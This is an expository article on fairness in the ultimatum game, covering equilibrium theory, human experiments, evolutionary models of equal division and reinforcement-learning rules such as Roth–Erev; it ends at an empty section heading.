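# Fairness in the ultimatum game among reinforcement-learning agents, and what it adds to evolutionary game theory

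## The ultimatum game, what self-interest predicts and what people do

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, makes a single offer of how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Economists and psychologists have used the game to study bargaining and fairness since the early 1980s, partly because its rules are simple and partly because people who play it for real money do not behave as purely self-interested players would. More recently, researchers have simulated the game with populations whose members copy one another and with agents that learn by trial and error, to find out how an even split could arise among players who start with no notion of fairness.

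### Rules and payoffs

Let the sum be 1. The proposer offers the responder a share p, between 0 and 1. The responder's acceptance threshold q is the smallest offer the responder will take. If p is at least q, the proposer earns 1 − p and the responder earns p. If p is below q, both earn nothing.

The threshold slightly simplifies the original game, in which the responder sees the offer before accepting or refusing it. In that game, a responder could accept 0.5 but refuse both 0.3 and 0.8, which a threshold rules out. Few people seem to want to respond that way. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that most responders become steadily less willing to accept as offers shrink, although a small number turn down the rare offers of more than half. Thresholds are also practical in the laboratory, because an experimenter can ask responders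 in advance for the least they would accept.

Simulations usually allow only a few values of p and q. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of learning agents, restricts both to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives nine possible combinations. Each cell below shows the proposer's payoff, then the responder's.

| | Threshold q = 0.3 | Threshold q = 0.5 | Threshold q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
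| **Offer p = 0.3** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Offer p = 0.5** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Offer p = 0.8** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |

Three of the nine meetings end without a deal. In the other six, the payoffs add up to 1, so every deal gives the pair the same total, and the players differ only over how to split it.

### Three equilibria, and the case for the lowest

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each column of the table shows what the proposer earns against one threshold. Against a threshold of 0.3, offers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 earn 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, so 0.3 is best. Against 0.5, they earn 0, 0.5 and 0.2, so 0.5 is best. Against 0.8, only an offer of 0.8 earns anything. The proposer's best offer always equals the threshold, so a pair can be an equilibrium only if the offer and threshold match.

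Each row shows what the responder earns from a given offer at each threshold. Facing an offer of 0.3, a responder with a threshold of 0.3 earns 0.3 and would earn nothing with a higher one. Facing 0.5, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 earn the same, and facing 0.8, all three do. So the responder in a matching pair never gains by changing its threshold either, and low–low, half–half and high–high are all Nash equilibria. A responder who only meets offers of half earns 0.5 whether it demands half or less, so demanding half doesn't reduce its earnings until a lower offer arrives.

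The result also holds with more than three options. As Güth and Kocher point out, every possible split of the sum is an equilibrium outcome, because if the responder accepts only a given share or more, the proposer can do no better than to offer that share. The responder doesn't have to refuse every low offer. If responders always accept 0.5 and sometimes accept 0.3, a proposer who offers 0.3 expects 0.7 times the chance of acceptance, which is less than the sure 0.5 once responders refuse more than two in seven of these offers.

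A stricter test, subgame perfection, removes most of these equilibria. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player relies on a threat that they would not want to carry out. Half–half fails this test. The proposer offers 0.5 because the responder would refuse 0.3, but a responder who was actually offered 0.3 would do better to accept it than to get nothing. High–high fails for the same reason. Only a threshold of 0.3 involves no refusal that leaves the responder worse off, and the best offer against it is 0.3. If players can divide the sum finely, the surviving offer is the smallest possible positive amount, or even zero, since a responder offered zero loses nothing by accepting.

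This test makes sense when the responder sees the offer before answering. The agents of Zheng and colleagues pick p and q independently in each round, so a responder never has a chance to go back on a threat. Weak dominance gives the same answer in this case. A threshold of 0.3 never earns the responder less than a higher threshold does, and it earns more against an offer of 0.3, so it weakly dominates the higher thresholds. Once the dominated thresholds are eliminated, the proposer again offers 0.3. But the low threshold has an advantage only while somebody is making low offers. If players drift and adjust instead of deducing, it is an open question which equilibrium they end up in and what pushes them there.

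### What Homo economicus would do

The prediction that the proposer will make the lowest offer assumes that players are what economists call *Homo economicus*, people who reason perfectly and care only about their own payoff. Economists derive this prediction by working backwards from the responder, who moves last.

A responder who is offered 0.3 gets 0.3 by accepting and nothing by refusing. This comparison assumes that the game ends there. If the same two people were to meet again, a refusal might change the next offer, and the responder would have to weigh that too.

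The responder then takes the larger amount. This step assumes that the responder cares only about their own money, which Güth and Kocher call material opportunism. The choice requires very little reasoning, since the responder need only see that some money is better than none.

Next, the proposer predicts what the responder will do, which requires being sure that the responder is self-interested. A perfectly selfish proposer who suspects that the responder might take offence could sensibly offer much more. Last, the proposer keeps as much as possible, which assumes that the proposer is self-interested too. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, add the assumption that the proposer knows that the responder knows that the proposer is selfish. Falk needs this for a longer game with a counter-offer. In the plain ultimatum game, the responder has no reason to consider what the proposer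 is thinking.

In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) argue that the assumption that people want only money is an addition to game theory. The theory itself requires each player to have consistent preferences over outcomes, and it allows a preference for equal shares as readily as a preference for money. On this view, a person who refuses 0.3 may be perfectly rational, and the refusal contradicts only the added assumption. Evolutionary and learning models instead drop the assumption of perfect reasoning and keep players whose success depends on their own payoffs alone.

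### Three meanings of fairness

In this literature, "fairness" can mean an equal outcome, in which each player gets half; the fair strategy, which is to offer half as proposer and demand half as responder; or a preference for equality, which is a willingness to give up money to avoid an unequal split. Many disputes come from confusing these meanings.

Players can end up with equal shares without using the fair strategy. In the table, an offer of 0.5 to a responder with a threshold of 0.3 gives equal shares, though the responder would have accepted less. Over many rounds, two players who both use the low strategy and take turns as proposer average 0.5 each, earning 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next. Two players who always split evenly earn the same average, though none of the deals between the low-strategy players is fair.

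A proposer may offer half out of fear of refusal, without any preference for equality. To separate the two motives, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the responder has no veto and receives whatever the proposer gives. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017), a meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results, recounts how Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 and found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game. Falk notes that when real money was at stake, the most common gift in their dictator game was zero, although some subjects still clustered around an equal split. In 1995 Bolton and Zwick removed the threat with an "impunity game", in which a refusal cost only the responder. In the last five rounds, every offer was the one self-interest predicts. Much of the generosity in ultimatum offers therefore comes from fear of refusal.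 How much varies with the setting, however, and the 2017 meta-analysis found the gap between the two games harder to detect in less economically developed countries.

In the best-known model of a preference for equality, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a responder who receives a share p of less than half values the deal at p − α(1 − 2p). Here 1 − 2p is the gap between the two shares, and α measures how much the responder dislikes getting the smaller one. Refusing is worth zero, so the responder accepts when p is at least α/(1 + 2α). *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* lists 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 as the values of α that Fehr and Schmidt used to fit earlier ultimatum experiments. These correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.44. The threshold stays below half however large α becomes, so this preference explains why people refuse small offers, but it makes them insist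 on half only when the available options are coarse. For example, if the only options are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, anyone with α above 0.75 refuses 0.3 and behaves exactly like a player who demands half.

People also care about how a split comes about. Van Damme and colleagues report that responders accept a nine-to-one split more readily when it results from chance, or when the rules leave the proposer no fairer option. The money is the same, so responders who reject an unfair offer are partly rejecting the proposer's choice to make it.

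### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. According to Falk's summary, 21 proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. The mean offer was 37%, and the most common was exactly half, which seven proposers chose. When the subjects played again a week later, the mean fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Proposers had moved some way towards the self-interested prediction, but those whose offers were refused earned nothing.

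The same paper included a second, rarely mentioned game. The proposer sorted five black and nine white chips into two piles, and the responder chose which one to keep. Every chip was worth 2 to the proposer, while a black chip was worth 2 to the responder and a white one 1. A self-interested proposer separates the colours, so the responder takes the black chips for 10 and the proposer keeps the white ones for 18. In van Damme's account, self-interest predicted play much better here than in the ultimatum game, perhaps because players had to do some arithmetic to see how unequal the deal was.

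*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. It left out experiments without real money and those that gave proposers only a few possible splits. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. Proposers offered a slightly smaller share when the sums were larger. Going from the smallest stakes in the data to the largest, which exceeded a sixth of a country's yearly income per head, lowered the offer by less than six percentage points. Inexperienced players offered more. More than a third of the results came from the United States, and nearly two-thirds came from samples made up mostly of economics or business students.

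Papers on evolving and learning agents tend to reduce these results to two figures. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, write that most offers fall between 40% and 50% and that people often reject offers below 20%. Both claims hold up, with some qualification. Falk tabulates 875 offers from several experiments, and 71% of them are between 40% and 50%, with the share in individual samples ranging from 57% to 83%. It would be less accurate to give 40–50% as the average offer, because the pooled mean is at the very bottom of that range and the 1982 means are below it.

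The figure for refusals is sound for the usual subject pools but rests on less evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. Güth and Kocher put acceptance close to zero for offers well under 20%, and *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. But proposers seldom make such offers. Only about 33 of the 875 offers in Falk's table (3.8%) are that low. In some places people accept them. Falk reproduces results from small-scale societies in which the Machiguenga of Peru refused one low offer in ten, while responders in the larger Hadza camps in Tanzania refused four in five.

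Proposers do rather well, given how responders behave. If responders always accept half, an offer of 20% earns the proposer more only when over 62.5% of them accept it, and far fewer do. Güth and Kocher conclude that, at actual refusal rates, the most profitable offer is either half or about 40%. Proposers also seem to adjust to local responders. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo in 1991, the most common first-round offer was half in all four cities. By the tenth round it had fallen to 40% in Jerusalem, where responders were readiest to accept low offers, but was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana. A selfish proposer who knew the local refusal rates could have done much the same. The responders' behavior is harder to explain, because those who refuse an offer in a single anonymous meeting give up money and get nothing back.

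In 1985, Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton disputed the conclusion that self-interest had failed to predict behaviour. In their two-stage game, the responder could reject the first offer and make a counter-offer, but over only a quarter of the original sum. Self-interest then predicts a first offer of about 25 pence in the pound. The most common offer was 50 pence on the first play, but it dropped to 25 when the responders took over as proposers. Falk notes that the experiment was flawed because its instructions told subjects they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz then ran versions in which self-interest predicted more extreme offers, and players did not come close to those predictions even with experience. Mean offers moved towards an even split in both games, rising from 24% to 33% where self-interest predicted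 10%, and from 30% to 41% where it predicted 90%.

### Two ways for behaviour to change, and what repetition adds

*Homo economicus* arrives at an equilibrium by thought. Other players get there by adjusting, and models of the adjustment come in two main kinds.

One is selection or imitation. Evolutionary game theorists model a population of players with different strategies, in which the strategies that earn more spread. In their standard tool, the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. This growth comes from offspring in biology and from copying higher earners among people. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, call this copying "imitation learning", a phrase that in machine learning means training a system on demonstrations.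 They cite experiments in which imitation accounted for roughly 62% of people's strategic choices, but note the difficulty that people often see what others do without seeing what they earn.

The other is reinforcement learning, in which players try different actions and increasingly repeat those that have earned them higher payoffs, without considering what anyone else earns. Two players in the same game can develop quite different habits because their histories differ.

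Both kinds of change can happen in one-off meetings with strangers. In a repeated game, the same two players meet round after round and can react to what happened before. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rounds count. A player multiplies the next round's payoff by γ when comparing it with the present one, and a payoff two rounds away by γ². With γ at 0.9, receiving 0.3 in every round is worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 and so on, which comes to 3, and receiving 0.5 in every round is worth 5. With γ at 0, only the present round counts. Models of repeated games often use a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows, which reduces the weight of future payoffs in the same way. A responder who refuses an offer of 0.3 still gives up 0.3 in that round, but the refusal may affect the partner's next offer, so a selfish responder can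 no longer decide just by comparing 0.3 with nothing.

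## How evolutionary models explain equal division

In most evolutionary models of the ultimatum game, each member of a population has a fixed offer and a fixed acceptance threshold, and strategies that earn more become more common. In the basic version of the game, the population usually evolves to make the low offers that a rational, self-interested player would make, and everyone accepts them. But selection acts only weakly against responders who refuse offers that are rarely made. Some explanations of fair division rely on this, while others add conditions that make refusing low offers advantageous.

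### The replicator equation with two offers

The replicator equation describes a very large population in which a share xᵢ of the members uses strategy i:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here πᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against the current population, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy that nobody uses cannot appear, because its share stays at zero. Some rules of individual learning lead to the same equation as reproduction and imitation.

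In the mini-ultimatum game, proposers offer either half the pot or a smaller share l. Every responder accepts half, and a fraction y of them also accept l. A proposer who offers half always earns 0.5, while one who offers l earns (1 − l)y on average, because they keep 1 − l only if the responder accepts. Low offers therefore earn more only if y exceeds 0.5/(1 − l). When l is 0.2, this threshold is 62.5%, the figure given earlier.

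A responder who accepts everything earns l more than one who refuses, but only on meeting a low offer, which happens in a share 1 − x of games. The average gain from accepting is thus l(1 − x). If one proposer in a hundred offers 0.2, a responder who refuses such offers loses 0.002 per game. Putting both payoff differences into the replicator equation gives:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[0.5 − (1 − l)y]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)l(1 − x)

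The second expression is never negative, so the share of responders who accept low offers never falls. But the expression shrinks towards zero as low offers disappear, so the outcome depends on which population changes first. Suppose l = 0.2 and half the proposers start by offering half. If half the responders accept low offers at the start, the share of equal offers climbs to about 57%. By then 62.5% of responders accept low offers, and from that point low offers earn proposers more than equal offers and eventually replace them. If only 30% of responders accept low offers at the start, change stops when every proposer offers half and about 47% of responders are still willing to take less.

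The second outcome looks like fair division, but it isn't stable. Once low offers are gone, both kinds of responder earn 0.5 every time, so their shares can drift. If chance or a few low offers push the share who accept low offers above 62.5%, low offers become more profitable on average than equal ones. An explanation of equal division therefore has to include a reason why enough responders keep refusing low offers.

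### Noise among the responders

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, argued that ordinary error could do this. In their model, agents sometimes mistake the ultimatum game for some other game and pick up a strategy that has nothing to do with it. A noise level δ gives the fraction who do so, and the replicator equation gains a second term:

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(θᵢ − xᵢ)

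Here θᵢ is the probability that a confused agent ends up with strategy i. Proposers and responders form separate populations and can have different noise levels.

The two-offer version shows how noise protects refusal. Gale and colleagues divide a sum of 4, with an equal offer of 2 and a low offer of 1, so low offers pay only if more than two-thirds of responders accept them. Confused responders are as likely to refuse a low offer as to accept it, and their errors pull y towards one half. Selection pulls y up towards 1, but its strength depends on how many low offers there are. When nearly everyone offers half, the only low offers come from confused proposers. Balancing selection against noise in both populations gives a condition on the two noise levels:

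δ(responders)/δ(proposers) = y(1 − y)/[(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

For y between one half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the condition has no solution and the population moves to the low offer. If they are noisier than that, a stable state appears in which nearly all proposers offer half. At a ratio of ten, for example, about 53% of responders accept low offers in that state, well below the two-thirds needed to make such offers profitable. Only the ratio matters, so both noise levels can be arbitrarily small. The low-offer outcome is also stable, and the population's starting point determines which of the two it reaches.

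The full game in the same paper has a sum of 40 and allows every whole-number offer and threshold from 1 to 40. Gale and colleagues started with all strategies equally common, spread the errors evenly over the 40 strategies and ran the equations until the shares stopped changing. The most common offer then depended on the relative noise:

| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Most common offer, out of 40 |
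|---|---|
| Ten times as high, or more | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| A tenth | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth, or less | 1 |

Gale and colleagues suggest that responders are the noisier population because people pay less attention when less is at stake. Near the low outcome, a responder loses almost nothing by choosing badly, while a proposer who misjudges the threshold can lose nearly everything. When the researchers tied each population's noise to the gap between its best and worst expected payoffs, responders were two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the most common offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tried.

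An offer of nine out of 40 is 22.5%, far from an equal split. Even when all proposers started by offering 20 and all responders by demanding 20, the offer fell to 10. With forty options, a proposer can offer one unit less and lose only the few responders who insist on that unit, whereas a proposer who switches to the low offer in the stable state of the two-offer game loses between 41% and 50% of deals. Gale and colleagues also raised the probability that a confused player would choose 20 to as much as 0.95, and the outcome hardly changed. They do not stress the 20% figure, which depends on how the errors are distributed. They claim that learning can stop well short of the subgame-perfect equilibrium. They suppose that offers are higher in laboratories because people bring habits from everyday bargaining, where the person receiving an offer usually has more power than a responder does.

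An experimental contrast supports the argument. In the Best Shot game, two people contribute in turn to a public good, and self-interest again predicts a very unequal outcome in favour of the first mover. Prasnikar and Roth found that players reach that outcome, although they do not in the ultimatum game. Gale and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which the alternative outcome survives only if second movers contribute no more than about 11% of the time. Errors that split second movers evenly between contributing and not contributing therefore cannot keep the population there. Anyone who attributes equal division to a general taste for equal outcomes would have to explain why that taste is strong in one game and absent in the other.

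The main objection is that the errors themselves raise what players demand. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point out that someone who picks a strategy at random from the whole range demands half on average, so when the rest of the population demands little, such errors mostly push demands up. When they replaced these errors with small steps up or down from a player's current strategy, they needed far more noise to reach similar offers. Their two illustrations use error rates of 0.15 for random errors and 0.75 for small steps.

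### Information about past acceptances

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) let responders benefit from refusing low offers by allowing proposers to find out what a responder has accepted before. They began with a single population in which everyone plays both roles, and with two possible offers, a low offer l and a higher offer h of just under half. Low players offer l and accept it. Fair players offer h and reject l. Generous players offer h but would accept l.

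Without information, low players eventually take over any mixture of low, fair and generous players. Fair and generous players earn the same from each other, so their proportions drift. Once generous players are common enough, low players can exploit them and spread.

Nowak and colleagues then assumed that proposers who normally offer h sometimes discover that a responder accepts less, and lower their offer. On average, they give generous players h − a. Fair players therefore do better than generous ones whenever the two meet, however small a is, because only fair players always receive the full h. Steady selection for high thresholds replaces the drift that had let low players invade. An all-low population and an all-fair population are both stable. When only these two strategies compete, the fair one wins from the larger set of starting points whenever h is below 1/2 + a.

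One simulation of the full game used 100 players, each acting about 50 times per generation in each role. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring's offers and acceptance thresholds (the smallest offers they would accept) differed from their parents' by up to 0.005. Proposers offered the lower of their usual offer and the smallest amount they knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, they offered slightly less to test whether the responder would accept it. When nobody heard about earlier deals, offers and thresholds fell close to zero. As the fraction of players who heard about them grew, both approached one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. Unlike repeated play with one partner, this mechanism does not require the same two players to meet twice.

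But the model does not explain why offers stop at half, because that limit comes from an assumption. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies with p + q no greater than 1, reasoning that a player should not demand more as a responder than they keep as a proposer. They acknowledge that without this restriction, good information about thresholds drives both offers and thresholds towards 1. A proposer who knows the threshold exactly can only match it or lose the deal, so the responder in effect makes the offer.

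Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt the model without the restriction. Proposers see the responder's threshold with a fixed probability, and the amount they are willing to match also evolves. As this probability increased, average thresholds rose, as did average offers to responders whose thresholds proposers could not see. A modest probability was enough to move both well above zero. When proposers always saw the threshold, responders had all the bargaining power. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect that in real life proposers would find it easier to commit themselves than responders do, which would keep offers below half, but their model does not include this difference.

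A second objection is that people refuse low offers in anonymous laboratory games, where a refusal cannot improve anyone's reputation. Defenders have to say that the disposition to refuse low offers evolved where others could recognise it and persists in anonymous settings. Akdeniz and van Veelen call the mechanism commitment. Refusing an offer costs money, but being known as someone who refuses brings better offers. On this account, people should mind an unfair split more when the proposer chose it freely, and experiments show that responders accept a lopsided split more readily when it results from chance.

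### Neighbours on a lattice

In the models so far, the population is well mixed, meaning that any player can meet any other. In spatial models, players sit on a grid, play only with their neighbours and may copy their neighbours' strategies. Karen Page and her colleagues found in 2000 that much fairer strategies evolve in spatial models than in well-mixed ones.

Payoffs along the border between two groups show why fairer strategies can spread. Suppose everyone in one group offers and demands 0.4, everyone in the other offers and demands 0.2, and each player plays both roles with each of four neighbours. Two neighbours with the same strategy earn 1 each. When players from different groups meet, the 0.2 player accepts 0.4 and leaves the other 0.6, but the 0.4 player refuses 0.2, so both get nothing from that game. A border player with three neighbours from its own group therefore earns 3.6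 if it plays 0.4 and 3.4 if it plays 0.2. Since players tend to copy neighbours who earn more, the fairer group expands. A single 0.4 player surrounded by 0.2 players earns only 2.4, less than its neighbours, so the strategy needs a small cluster to get started. If the fairer group offers and demands x, its members earn 1 − 2x more than their opponents in each meeting between groups. This advantage falls to zero at one half, and strategies above half lose ground to those just below them.

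Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, showed that this result depends on how finely players can divide the sum. They divided the ranges of p and q into N equal intervals each, which gave N² strategies, and assigned these at random to players on square grids of up to 1,600 by 1,600. A player was more likely to pass its strategy to a random neighbour the more its payoff exceeded the neighbour's. The neighbour adopted the same intervals but drew its own exact values within them.

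With N at 3 or 5, the fair strategy died out. Two strategies survived together, both with thresholds in the lowest interval. One made offers in that same interval, and the other made offers one interval higher. With N above 5, one strategy took over the grid, usually with offers one interval above its threshold. The table gives the midpoints of the intervals that won most often.

| Intervals for p and for q | Winning offer | Winning threshold |
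|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 161 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The border payoffs suggest a reason for this pattern, which Szolnoki and colleagues do not derive. A player who offers and demands x out-earns a slightly less demanding neighbour by 1 − 2x, however small the difference. A player who undercuts a generous neighbour by one step gains an advantage of twice the step. Undercutting therefore wins while offers are still low if steps are large, but if steps are small, higher demands win until x is close to half.

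The result held when the researchers rewired a tenth of the links to randomly chosen players, and when players copied the interval's midpoint exactly. It matters for comparisons with other simulations, because many use only a handful of offers. The learning agents of Zheng and colleagues choose from three, and Szolnoki and colleagues found no fair division on a grid with that number. Copying neighbours is therefore a poor explanation for any fairness that emerges with so few options.

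Other details of the spatial models also affect the outcome. When Szolnoki and colleagues ran their coarse strategies in a mixed population, the survivors offered less than half and demanded more than half, so nobody made a deal. Nowak and colleagues instead found low offers. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (2015) describes a grid on which proposers and responders evolve as separate populations. Under strong selection, offers and thresholds tended to settle around 0.05. Occasionally, a proposer with a high offer and a responder with a high threshold appeared at the same site and spread together, and both values rose rapidly before falling again.

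### Chance in finite populations

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance effects average out. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), simulating 100 players who each met all the others in both roles. At each step, one randomly chosen player changed strategy. With probability u, the player drew a new offer and threshold at random between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the player copied someone else, chosen with probability proportional to exp(wπ), where π is that person's average payoff and w is the strength of selection. When w is near zero, payoffs hardly affect who is copied, and when it is large, players copy only the most successful.

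If selection is weak, the best strategy depends on how often players randomly change strategy. When they do so very often, every strategy is present at once, and the best one is whichever earns the most against a random opponent. A random responder's minimum acceptable offer is at or below p with probability p. A proposer who offers p keeps 1 − p if the offer is accepted, so the expected payoff is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A responder facing random offers earns the most by accepting all of them.

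When random changes are rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one arrives. Success then means out-earning one rival at a time. Consider a player who offers and demands x, and a rival who offers and demands y, where y can be anything between 0 and 1. If y is lower, the first player is ahead by 1 − 2x, as on the grid. If y is higher, the first player is ahead by 2y − 1, which is negative when the rival demands less than half. Averaged over all rivals, the lead is:

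x(1 − 2x) + x(1 − x) = 2x − 3x²

The lead is largest at x = 1/3. A player with a lower x loses to too many rivals, and one with a higher x wins by too little. Rand and colleagues found that one third is still the most common offer and threshold when players can offer one amount and demand another.

Between these extremes, when the population size N times the chance of random change u is above 1, the most common strategy under weak selection is to offer p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and reject offers below q = 1/(2 + Nu). With N = 100 and u = 0.02, the offer is 0.375 and the threshold is 0.25, which is close to what people do. In simulations with stronger selection, average offers were also between 0.3 and 0.5 and average thresholds between 0.2 and 0.35 over a range of settings. Very strong selection brought back the strategy of low offers and low thresholds.

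Rand and colleagues tested two predictions on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. Weaker selection should raise both offers and the minimum offers people accept, while more random change should raise only offers. Participants who said it was less clear who around them was successful offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were less accurate offered more but did not demand more. Both results match the predictions, but the survey answers are loose proxies for the strength of selection and the rate of random change, and the study measured only correlations, at small stakes.

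Akdeniz and van Veelen raise the same objection to random errors here. When new strategies differed from old ones by at most 0.1, average offers and thresholds dropped, and rose again only under weaker selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that weak selection can produce any average between 0 and 0.5, because a population under no selection wanders over the whole range and averages one half. Rand and colleagues had anticipated this point and answered that the most common strategy, and not just the average, has a sizeable offer and threshold.

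Variation is harder for the model to explain. In a run with very weak selection and rare random changes, Akdeniz and van Veelen found that nearly everyone in the population used the same strategy at any one moment, but over time that shared strategy took almost every possible value. Offers and thresholds moved almost independently, so the average offer was below the average threshold nearly as often as above it. In experiments, people within one population differ a good deal, populations resemble one another much more closely than in the model, and offers tend to follow what local responders will accept.

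### What the explanations share and where they conflict

Debove, Baumard and André (2016), in *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, reviewed 36 theoretical models from the preceding 30 years, sorted them into six families and simulated five of the main ones to compare them. They found connections between the families but no consensus on what explains the evolution of fairness, and possibly not even a debate about it. They argue that this is partly because researchers use terms and concepts inconsistently.

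None of the four explanations described here assumes that players prefer equality. In all of them, a strategy spreads because of what its user earns, or by luck. The main thing each has to explain is why responders refuse low offers, because once enough of them do, a selfish proposer does well to offer more. The models differ mostly in how refusal survives.

The models disagree most about whether refusing an offer can benefit the responder. In Gale and colleagues' model it cannot, and refusal persists only because the responder loses so little. In Nowak and colleagues' model, refusing improves later offers. On a grid, or when two strategies compete in a small population, refusing can help because the other player loses more than the refuser. In a well-mixed group, this last advantage shrinks as the group grows. With N players, refusing an offer of x loses the responder x and the proposer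 1 − x, which lowers the average of the other N − 1 players by (1 − x)/(N − 1). The responder gains relative to that average only if x is below 1/N, or 1% in a group of 100. Refusing larger offers gives this advantage only if players are clustered or a demanding strategy has already become common by chance.

If refusing an offer only ever costs the responder money, a low threshold always does at least as well as a higher one, so selection should make higher thresholds rarer. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders had stated in advance what they would accept, and found that thresholds between a quarter and a half of the total were more common than thresholds below a quarter. They also examined whether selfish people might simply make mistakes. A selfish but error-prone responder should still accept any positive offer more often than not, since accepting always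 pays more. But in data pooled from eleven other experiments, people refused very low offers more often than they accepted them.

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that any successful model must include some benefit from refusing, which is a strong argument against the noise explanation. They also reject the finite-population model, but the case against it is less clear, because Rand and colleagues report that under moderate selection the most common threshold is above zero. The evidence favours Nowak and colleagues' explanation of why people refuse, even though their model needs an outside restriction to produce offers of half.

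The field has not converged on an explanation since the 2016 review. *A brief review on evolutionary game models for the emergence of fairness* (2025) still describes the emergence of fairness as a highly challenging problem. It covers mechanisms including networks, reputation, role assignment, stake size, spite and empathy.

Some recent work lets preferences evolve instead of fixed offers and thresholds. In this indirect approach, players act on their preferences, and the money they earn determines which preferences spread. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* applies the approach to a bargaining game in which two players simultaneously claim a low, middle or high share and get nothing if their claims exceed the total. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players also dislike inequality in either direction. Pairs play repeatedly, and each player responds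 to how often the partner has made each claim. Fair-minded players earned more money over these repeated games, and they took over the population from any starting share above zero under any process in which higher-earning types grow faster.

Learning was essential to this result. Earlier models assumed that players reach an equilibrium at once, and one from 2023 found that a dislike of inequality evolved only when players knew each other's type. In Torsell's model, what each type earns depends on how quickly a pair learns to agree and which division they settle on. Nobody in this game receives an offer and turns it down, so the model shows how a taste for equality could spread, but not that it would lead people to refuse low offers in the ultimatum game.

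## Learning from one's own payoffs without memory or foresight

Unlike the imitators in evolutionary models, a reinforcement learner changes its behaviour based only on its own earnings. The simplest kind has a probability of choosing each action. When an action earns a payoff, its probability rises, and larger payoffs raise it more. The learner treats every round alike, whatever happened in the previous one, and gives no weight to later rounds, so it cannot refuse a low offer in the hope of a better one. Psychologists call the tendency to repeat rewarded actions the law of effect and had documented it in animals by 1898.

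### The Roth–Erev rule

In Roth and Erev's *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), each player has a weight for every available action. The probability of choosing an action is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After each round, the player adds the payoff it earned to the weight of the action it used and leaves the other weights unchanged.

The simplified ultimatum game has a sum of 10, and the proposer can offer any whole number from 1 to 9, or 0.1 to 0.9 of the total. The responder's threshold can take the same nine values. Suppose both players start with equal weights that add up to 10, so every action has a weight of 1.11 and a probability of 11%. The proposer offers 0.3 to a responder whose threshold is 0.2, and the responder accepts. The proposer earns 7, which raises the weight on that offer to 8.11 out of a new total of 17. The offer's probability rises to 48%,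 and the other eight offers fall to 6.5% each. The responder earns 3, so the weight on its threshold becomes 4.11 out of 13, and the probability rises to only 32%. If the responder's threshold had been 0.4, neither player would have earned anything, and no weight would have changed.

As the weights grow, each new payoff changes the probabilities less. Once the total reaches 1,000, a payoff of 7 moves a probability by less than one percentage point. Human learning curves also start steep and then flatten, which is one reason Roth and Erev chose the rule.

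They ran three refined versions of it. The first had a cutoff, which permanently removed any action whose probability fell below 1%. The second had experimentation, in which a player credits a small part of each payoff, usually 5%, to the neighbouring actions. In the example above, the proposer would add 6.65 to the weight of the 0.3 offer and 0.175 to each of the weights of the 0.2 and 0.4 offers. The third combined experimentation with forgetting, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% per round. The total weight then stops growing at about a thousand times the average payoff, so the player's behaviour never becomes completely fixed.

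### Why responders learn more slowly

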